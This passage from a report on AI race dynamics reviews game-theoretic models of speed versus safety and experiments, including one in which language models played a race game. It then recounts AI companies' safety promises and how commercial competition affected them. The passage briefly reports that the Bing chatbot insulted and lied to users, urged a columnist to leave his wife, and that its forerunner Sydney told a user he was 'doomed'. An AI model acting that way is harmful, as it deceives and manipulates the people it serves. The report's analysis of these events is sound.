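With µ and e both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in this model from 50% to 80% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to 83% if every team knows them all. Extra teams can make the race safer only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field.

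Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more competitors increase the danger, but for a different reason. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.) In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

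They also found that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose a firm values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and AGI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. The winner can expect 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000, or −65, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −150. As Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

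This reasoning holds only if the danger stays about the same when a firm leaves. In the model, rivals slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the model also explains why a company might race while asking for regulation. A rule that applied to every firm would relieve the company of the pressure to keep up, so it could sincerely ask for one out of self-interest.

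The effect of money and computing power also depends on the number of firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms put some of them into safety, but above the critical number of firms they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power in an industry of two or three firms might therefore make AGI more dangerous.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year earlier, presents a model in which additional competitors have the opposite effect. Players compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, and everyone's survival is at stake if they cross a threshold whose position nobody knows. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. How reckless they can be in equilibrium depends entirely on the most reckless player.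 AI companies both compete for scarce resources and push towards limits that nobody can locate, so neither model is obviously right for them. The safety case for merging companies depends on which model fits better.

### Pacing and waiting

In the models so far, developers choose their safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment, from a standstill to a maximum. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions' readiness, and it rises at a constant rate slower than the firms' top speed. Danger begins when the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and generally grows as that firm gets further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with the threshold.

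In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, safety rises at half the firms' top speed. For the profits they assume, their formulas give cut-offs of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time for the effective rate of disaster during a race. Below 0.5, pacing cannot last, because a firm that races from the threshold earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, and at this level of danger that is more than it would earn by pacing. Above 1, racing by both firms cannot last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cut-offs, either pattern can last if both firms expect it.

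The example sets the rate at 0.9, where both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose one firm has a small lead and expects its rival to race regardless. If it slows down until the rival catches up and then races, its expected payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep a firm that cares only about profit racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But if safety has already fallen far enough behind, the leader never stops racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

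Fudenberg and Koh also studied what happens if a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a time. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so at intermediate levels of danger pacing may survive only if the delay is short. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge made races more dangerous, because teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use knowledge only to tell when a race is close. Firms that can respond also use it to check that a rival is holding back, and the threat of a renewed race gives the rival a reason to do so. AI companies can adjust their plans repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better, unless the companies believe that one final sprint will decide the race.

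Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. An early release wins market share and shows everyone whether the product is safe, while private testing gives less certain evidence. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays for only part of the harm.

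When the products are fairly likely to be safe, both firms may release them too early for fear of losing customers. This is more likely if the two products use similar technology, since they are then more likely to both be safe. As the probability of danger rises, each firm would rather let the other go first and learn from what happens, so fewer release early than would maximise their joint profits. When that probability is higher still, nobody releases early, with or without competition. In some conditions both firms release early only because each expects the other to.

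The firms' reluctance to go first mainly hurts the firms themselves. If an unsafe product could do great harm, the public is usually better off when neither firm releases one early. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that its owner can no longer control.

### Gan's calibrated model

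Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race between three companies through what forecasters call a takeoff, the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a company spends 50% of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. A company that halves the first share to 25% takes only four months longer to get through the takeoff, 22 months instead of 18, because compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research.

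Gan distinguishes two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from running the current model and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, which may behave unexpectedly, and it depends on how much capability the company gains. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A slower company therefore spends more months exposed to state hazard but knows more about safety each time it trains a more capable model.

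In the model, companies accept another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. Under a common rule, the month has to remove 0.25% of hazard to make up for the delay in profits. A company that slows down alone removes only a third as much of the industry's danger but still bears the full cost of its own delay, so its requirement triples to 0.75%. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which adds 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

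| Scenario | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company restrains itself and two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

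Restraint by one company alone achieves about 27% of what the full common rule would. Rivals slow down somewhat when one company almost stops. Their response to a smaller change depends on the prize, and they speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful that rivals would follow one firm's commitment, but Gan's result suggests that most of the danger may remain even when they follow.

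If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so no company would gain from moving faster, and each would take into account the full danger that its research added for everyone. Publishing findings does more than show rivals how advanced a company is, because rivals can use the findings to catch up. In practice, companies could delay publication or keep some research private, which would restore some of the competition. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

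Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concluded that the accord would not slow the race. Even if audits led every company to devote 25% of its compute to safety, the companies would raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance would be 4%. The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the model's design, in which audits affect only the safety share. A real auditor might find a fault that delays a release, but Gan did not try to model how well auditing works.

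The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of companies and a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend 50% on research, then adjusted the value of a head start until they would choose to. With that adjustment, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model therefore provides no evidence that a race would last 18 months. Its result is the 69 months, which depends on those assumptions and on others, such as an even split between the two kinds of hazard.

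The most important assumption is that safety research keeps reducing the hazard. At the assumed rate, the extra 51 months would reduce the hazard at the end of the takeoff to little more than 1% of what it would have been. If safety research did not reduce the hazard, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and the companies in the model would not slow down even under a common rule. Gan also holds safety spending at a fixed level, because serving customers earns the companies nothing in the model and they would otherwise move all their customers' compute into safety.

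When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to 25%, a common rule still helped, but it reduced the danger by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, the calibration fails. No value for a head start makes the companies spend exactly 50% on research, because they would spend more than that even if speed won them nothing. The calibration also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. If Gan keeps the value of a head start fixed instead, companies race harder when the takeoff is shorter. Median forecasts from AI researchers are often around 5%, below the 12% limit, but they do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan argues that the chance given such a takeoff should be higher.

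### Playing the race

Experiments show how people actually behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

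The more often players chose unsafe moves, the greater their risk of losing everything. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and it did not affect their opponents.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their two main predictions in advance, and neither held. People chose the unsafe option about equally often with ceilings of 60% and 90%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people did not behave as the model predicted. Players in that group chose the unsafe option somewhat more often.

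They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In their main analysis, the odds that a participant would make an unsafe move roughly doubled if the opponent had just made one. In their preregistered model, however, this effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance. Answering an unsafe move with another is sensible given the payoffs. Over an average race of nine rounds with a 60% ceiling, a participant whose opponent always played safe could expect 59 points by always playing safe and about 49 by always playing unsafe. If the opponent always played unsafe, the participant could expect about 5 points by always playing safe and about 27 by always playing unsafe.

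The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for players' first moves (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). After players had made an unsafe move themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, with those in front more likely to repeat it.

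Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether having a rival makes people take more risks. It also leaves out shared danger, because players risked only their own winnings.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The seven models they compared ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people, but almost every game by the two Claude models fitted one of two patterns.

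In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was in last place than when it was in the lead, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk.

Pham and colleagues tested separately whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that asked it to work out the current state of play and 17% of those about expected payoffs. They did not run this full test on the seven models in the main comparison, so those models may have understood the game better. But if a model cannot work out the state of play, its unsafe moves are not evidence that it favours risk. Researchers cannot yet use language models in place of people to study how people behave in races.

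### From models to real companies

None of this work uses measurements of how AI companies trade safety for speed. The models are most reliable on what follows from their assumptions. They show that rivalry can push developers who understand the danger into taking more risk, so self-interest alone cannot be assumed to keep them careful. But rivalry does not always have this effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sometimes hold back without a government requiring it, and in Choi and colleagues' model, firms sometimes wait longer than is in their own interest. The models disagree about whether adding a competitor makes things worse, so theory does not support the claim that it always does.

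Their numbers are much less reliable. Anyone using Gan's numbers would have to measure how much a head start is worth to a company and how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has good figures for either. Outsiders could more easily check how companies divide their compute, if the companies disclosed this.

Real developers may also hurry more than a model would predict from the prize alone, as the structural biologists Hill and Stein studied did, even though losing a race did them little harm. People, including a company's staff, may overestimate what they stand to lose or care about being first for its own sake.

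Most of these models also assume that developers know how dangerous the race is. In Gan's model, three companies that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would race even if the prize did not depend on speed. With the same prize, they would almost stop if they put the chance at 75%. Using such a model to predict what a company will do therefore requires knowing how dangerous its leaders believe their work is.

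## AI companies' promises of caution and the commercial race, 2015 to 2025

The founders of the leading AI companies said early on that their technology could be dangerous, and some promised in writing not to race. They made most of these promises before they had much to sell. Serious competition for customers began in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and the promises became harder to keep.

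### Promises before the products

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on threats to humanity, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. The open letter that followed on 11 January called for more research on making AI systems do what people want. The first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and over 8,000 people eventually signed. The signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

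The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, observed that even small improvements in AI had become worth large sums of money, which attracted more investment. It called this a "virtuous cycle" and did not ask anyone to slow down. In 2023, some of its signatories described the same cycle as a race.

Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, gave $10 million for research grants within days, according to Stop Killer Robots. Later that year he and Peter Thiel, both early investors in DeepMind, funded a rival, OpenAI, as TIME recounts. OpenAI grew out of concern about the danger of AI. Sam Altman, who became its chief executive, had emailed Musk in May that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

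In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. The participants drew up 23 principles, which about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) said that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". They also called for strict controls on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

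The race-avoidance principle came with no standards, and nobody had the job of checking whether developers followed it. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected reactions to the principle. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought it would be difficult to police. Musk said companies had to race or their competitors would crush them. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene called cutting corners selfish, because the only reason to do it is to gain a larger share of the benefits. But a developer can also race because it thinks the other side would do a worse job, as Altman's email shows.

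OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of building AGI (artificial general intelligence) might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

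In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, OpenAI was promising to lower its enmity towards a careful rival, which makes a race safer even if nothing else changes. But OpenAI would itself judge which rivals shared its values and how close they were to building AGI, and it left the details to later "case-by-case agreements". In the charter, it also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI. In 2023 OpenAI still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. It never announced that a rival had met the conditions, and its new principles of April 2026 omitted the promise (Euronews, 2026).

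### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI's first public act of restraint came in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on a subject, and OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version about 8% of the size instead. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

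Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported language researchers' complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to create hype. EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model before publishing, and that one headline then told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Others objected that nobody could verify results from a model they could not examine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that people who worked on AI policy mostly favoured OpenAI's decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it on the grounds that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media.

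In May OpenAI decided to release the model in stages, to look for misuse after each one. It published a version about a quarter of the full size that month, a half-size version in August and the whole model in November. Meanwhile Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had copied the model and would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to the company. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, did publish a copy. He told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model hindered work on countermeasures more than it hindered copying, because such models are the best tools for spotting their own output.

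OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the average was 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the August version. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous, as the critics said, but nobody knew that in February. OpenAI lost little by waiting nine months, because it had no product to sell and no rival was taking its customers. The delay also showed how briefly one developer can hold back a technology that others know how to build. OpenAI noted, when explaining its May release, that many groups could already train a model of that size.

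In early 2022, DeepMind researchers had found that most of the industry was training language models inefficiently. The company's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing the finding, known as Chinchilla, would help less scrupulous companies build more powerful models. DeepMind published it, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told TIME that one reason was that "we weren't the only people to know". In the same interview, he compared some people in AI to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dates the interview to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out.

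### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google had invented much of the underlying technology but had been wary of releasing it. In 2020 it judged a similar chatbot, Meena, too risky for the public.

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red". Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, describes what followed. Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, told her staff that they might have to compromise. A product would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80% or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch. Managers decided that the public would be more forgiving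 of new products if Google called them "experiments".

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Two days later Reuters found a factual error about a space telescope in Bard's first advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger) attributes the fall partly to the error and partly to a disappointing company event that added to investors' fears that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

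Google employees who tested Bard complained that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill. One wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 colleagues saw the message. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People told The New York Times that she removed their recommendation and played down the risks (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today). Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document. She also told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had made the decision. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

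Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had moved first, adding a chatbot to its search engine Bing on 7 February. Users found that in long conversations it insulted them, lied and sulked. It told a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, because long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". The company said its internal testing would not normally have included such long chats, and that it was running a public trial to find such cases.

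Microsoft had received earlier warnings, though. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what other people saw in February 2023, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the Bing chatbot. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing its new model GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Today (2023).

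Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had set it up in 2021, well before anyone required it. But a later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 with users in India without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting. Microsoft has confirmed that it ran the test.

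ChatGPT's release explains Google's change of pace better than it explains Microsoft's. The order of events at Google, the documents and a recording of Gennai all suggest that the company lowered its requirements because a rival had launched. Microsoft was also competing, since it wanted to overtake Google in search, but it began hurrying before anyone else's chatbot had succeeded. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been pushing every product team to adopt AI since the summer of 2022, it had begun breaking up one of its largest ethics teams that October, and the Indian complaint came a week before ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, told colleagues by email that worrying now about things they could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error", because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run.

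Both companies defended themselves, pointing out that they had limited the first releases and added filters. Microsoft said that hundreds of people still worked on ethics after it laid off the rest of the team in March. Some Google employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The harm that followed was mostly embarrassment and false information, far short of the catastrophes the companies' founders had warned about. The episode is good evidence that competition changed what managers were willing to release, but it doesn't show that they would have treated a graver danger the same way.

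### Two letters in the spring of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published another open letter on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories cited "profound risks to society and humanity" and an out-of-control race between laboratories. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

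More than 1,000 people signed the letter in the first days, including Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, whereas the leading biologists had signed Paul Berg's 1974 moratorium letter. Musk was an awkward signatory because he had incorporated his own AI company that same month.

TIME reported that many critics of the letter thought a pause was implausible, and some progressive AI researchers argued that talk of an apocalypse distracted people from the harm AI companies were already doing. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-4's successor. No laboratory announced a pause. Bove (2023) noted in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that the letter appeared just as technology companies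 were cutting the staff who worked on such concerns.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed it: Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about the danger, also signed, as did senior executives of Microsoft and Google.

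TIME found no Meta employees on the list. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had signed the 2015 letter but dismissed the idea that AI threatened human existence. Other critics repeated that the companies were neglecting present harms, and some suspected that warnings about all-powerful AI were a form of marketing. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring either present or future harms would be reckless.

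Marketing does not easily explain why Hassabis was raising long-term dangers with Google executives in 2013, when DeepMind had no product to advertise. The statement is strong evidence that the leaders who signed it knew their field was dangerous, but weaker evidence that they saw the danger in their own work. Signing committed them to nothing, and a person could sign while believing that only a rival's AI would cause the disaster. Altman was also calling for global regulation while objecting to the European Union's proposed rules.

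In July seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, and in November governments met in Britain for the first summit on AI safety. Officials had begun some of this work before the statement, so it is hard to say how much the signatures contributed. None of the companies whose leaders had signed stopped training larger models.

### The right to warn

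In May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Reporters then revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing valuable shares. The company said it would stop.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter on what they called a right to warn. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, list the four things that the signatories asked of AI companies:

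- make no agreements that stop people criticising the company over risks
- give employees and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns
- support a culture of open criticism
- do not punish people who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed

The letter's signatories argued that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that outsiders knew too little to provide it. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but few of the dangers that worried the signatories involved illegal acts. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed.

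The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to talk to the press about launches they disliked. This is a real drawback, since a safety researcher who hears about a model late can do little to change it. But the signatories had asked for protection only where other processes had failed, and the Drinkers' experience with the radium company shows the danger of silencing the only people who know about a hazard. In September 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of companies that train the most capable AI models when they report catastrophic risks.

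### From six months to a few days

In January 2023 Google told its staff that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the word obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. Reports about OpenAI's testing are one of the few ways outsiders can judge whether it did so.

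OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and released it in March 2023, which left about six months for testing and improvements. During that time it gave early versions to outside specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Microsoft was running a version of the model in Bing for the last five weeks before the release, so the six months were not quite as cautious as they sound.

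OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported employees' complaints that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One person said "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

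In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, sometimes less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats a current tester's view that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, and some also said the company no longer thoroughly tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. It also defended testing nearly finished versions of a model instead of the one it released, saying the two were practically the same.

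The number of days between the start of testing and the launch is an imperfect measure of care. A hundred people could do the same amount of work in less than three weeks as ten people do in 26. Software can now put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Some releases are small changes to a model the company has already studied, so testers can build on earlier results, whereas GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance. A long gap may also include weeks when testing was finished and the company was waiting for computers or a marketing campaign.

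Longer testing can reveal dangers that nobody has thought to look for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. More testers might have found them sooner, but a set of automated questions covers only the dangers its designers had in mind. The company also needs time to act on what testers find. If the results arrive the evening before a launch, somebody has to cancel it, which can be hard, as engineers found when they tried to stop the Challenger launch.

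Safety tests had no public quality scores like those Hill and Stein used to measure how haste affected protein structures. Outsiders would have learned more from the hours testers worked, the number of serious problems they missed, and how often their findings delayed a release. The shorter testing times and the testers' own complaints suggest that competition was reducing care at OpenAI, but they do not show by how much. OpenAI's testing was also in the news partly because its employees talked to reporters.

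### If a rival goes first

From 2023 the leading companies published safety frameworks, which set out the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have before further training, internal use or release. Several allowed for the possibility that a competitor would be less careful.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times report. Under the revision, OpenAI might relax its requirements if another frontier company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had changed, publicly announce that it was relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

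Anthropic had a similar provision in its policy of October 2024. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the American government for regulation. The first version of the policy, in 2023, had allowed weaker safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them.

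One argument for such clauses is that safeguards may achieve little once the same help is available elsewhere. If everyone who wants a chatbot to help plan an attack can use a rival's model that answers anything, OpenAI's refusal stops nobody. It might still annoy legitimate users and drive them to the less careful company. A company that states its conditions in advance is also more honest than one that makes an absolute promise and breaks it under pressure. And a conditional promise can encourage restraint, as the threat of a renewed race does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

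That last benefit depends on the rival not wanting its competitors to lower their standards. A company that has already released an unprotected model may welcome the change, because it would no longer stand out as careless. So the clauses seem to do more to let careful companies lower their standards than to discourage a rival from releasing such a model.

The argument about availability also has limits. If ten of the 100 attackers cannot get the rival's model to work, perhaps because it needs expensive computers, OpenAI's safeguards still stop those ten. Governments may later force the rival to withdraw its model, but that will help less if a second company offers the same thing. The argument hardly applies to loss of control, because each uncontrolled system is a separate source of danger. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least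 one of them does is 9.75%.

The company that would gain from relaxing its safeguards also decides whether the conditions for doing so are met. Like the scientists at Asilomar in 1975, it could easily judge its rival's work reckless and its own harmless. OpenAI's duty to announce any change partly remedies this, because outsiders could then dispute the decision. By the end of 2025, no company had announced that it had used such a clause. But if each company matched its least careful rival, one reckless developer could lower the standard for all of them, as in the unilateralist's curse.

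### The superintelligence statement

In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI development became a race, the harder it would be to keep the technology safe. He thought that rules would work only if most nations agreed to them and that such agreement was becoming less likely.

That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. The statement's concerns ranged from the loss of jobs and freedoms to human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right. Hinton and Bengio signed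 again. The number of signatories later passed 134,000. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected that the statement gave no details of how a prohibition would work, and that one would be very difficult to implement. Somebody would have to decide which research counted as work on superintelligence and check for it in every country capable of doing it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people work out a policy's details only after enough of them have agreed on its aim. By the end of 2025, no government had adopted the prohibition.

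Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, but none of them signed this call for a prohibition. They may have thought a ban unenforceable, as Ball did, or believed that they could manage the danger. Each also had far more to lose by 2025. Fear of falling behind does not fully explain why they didn't sign, because the prohibition would have stopped their rivals too.

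## What AI researchers say about the dangers, 2016 to 2026

The signatures of a few chief executives are little evidence of what the thousands of other people who do AI research think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began in 2016. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey from University College London (UCL). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that also tested how well respondents knew the ideas of AI safety research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on long interviews instead.

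| Study | When | Who received an invitation | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
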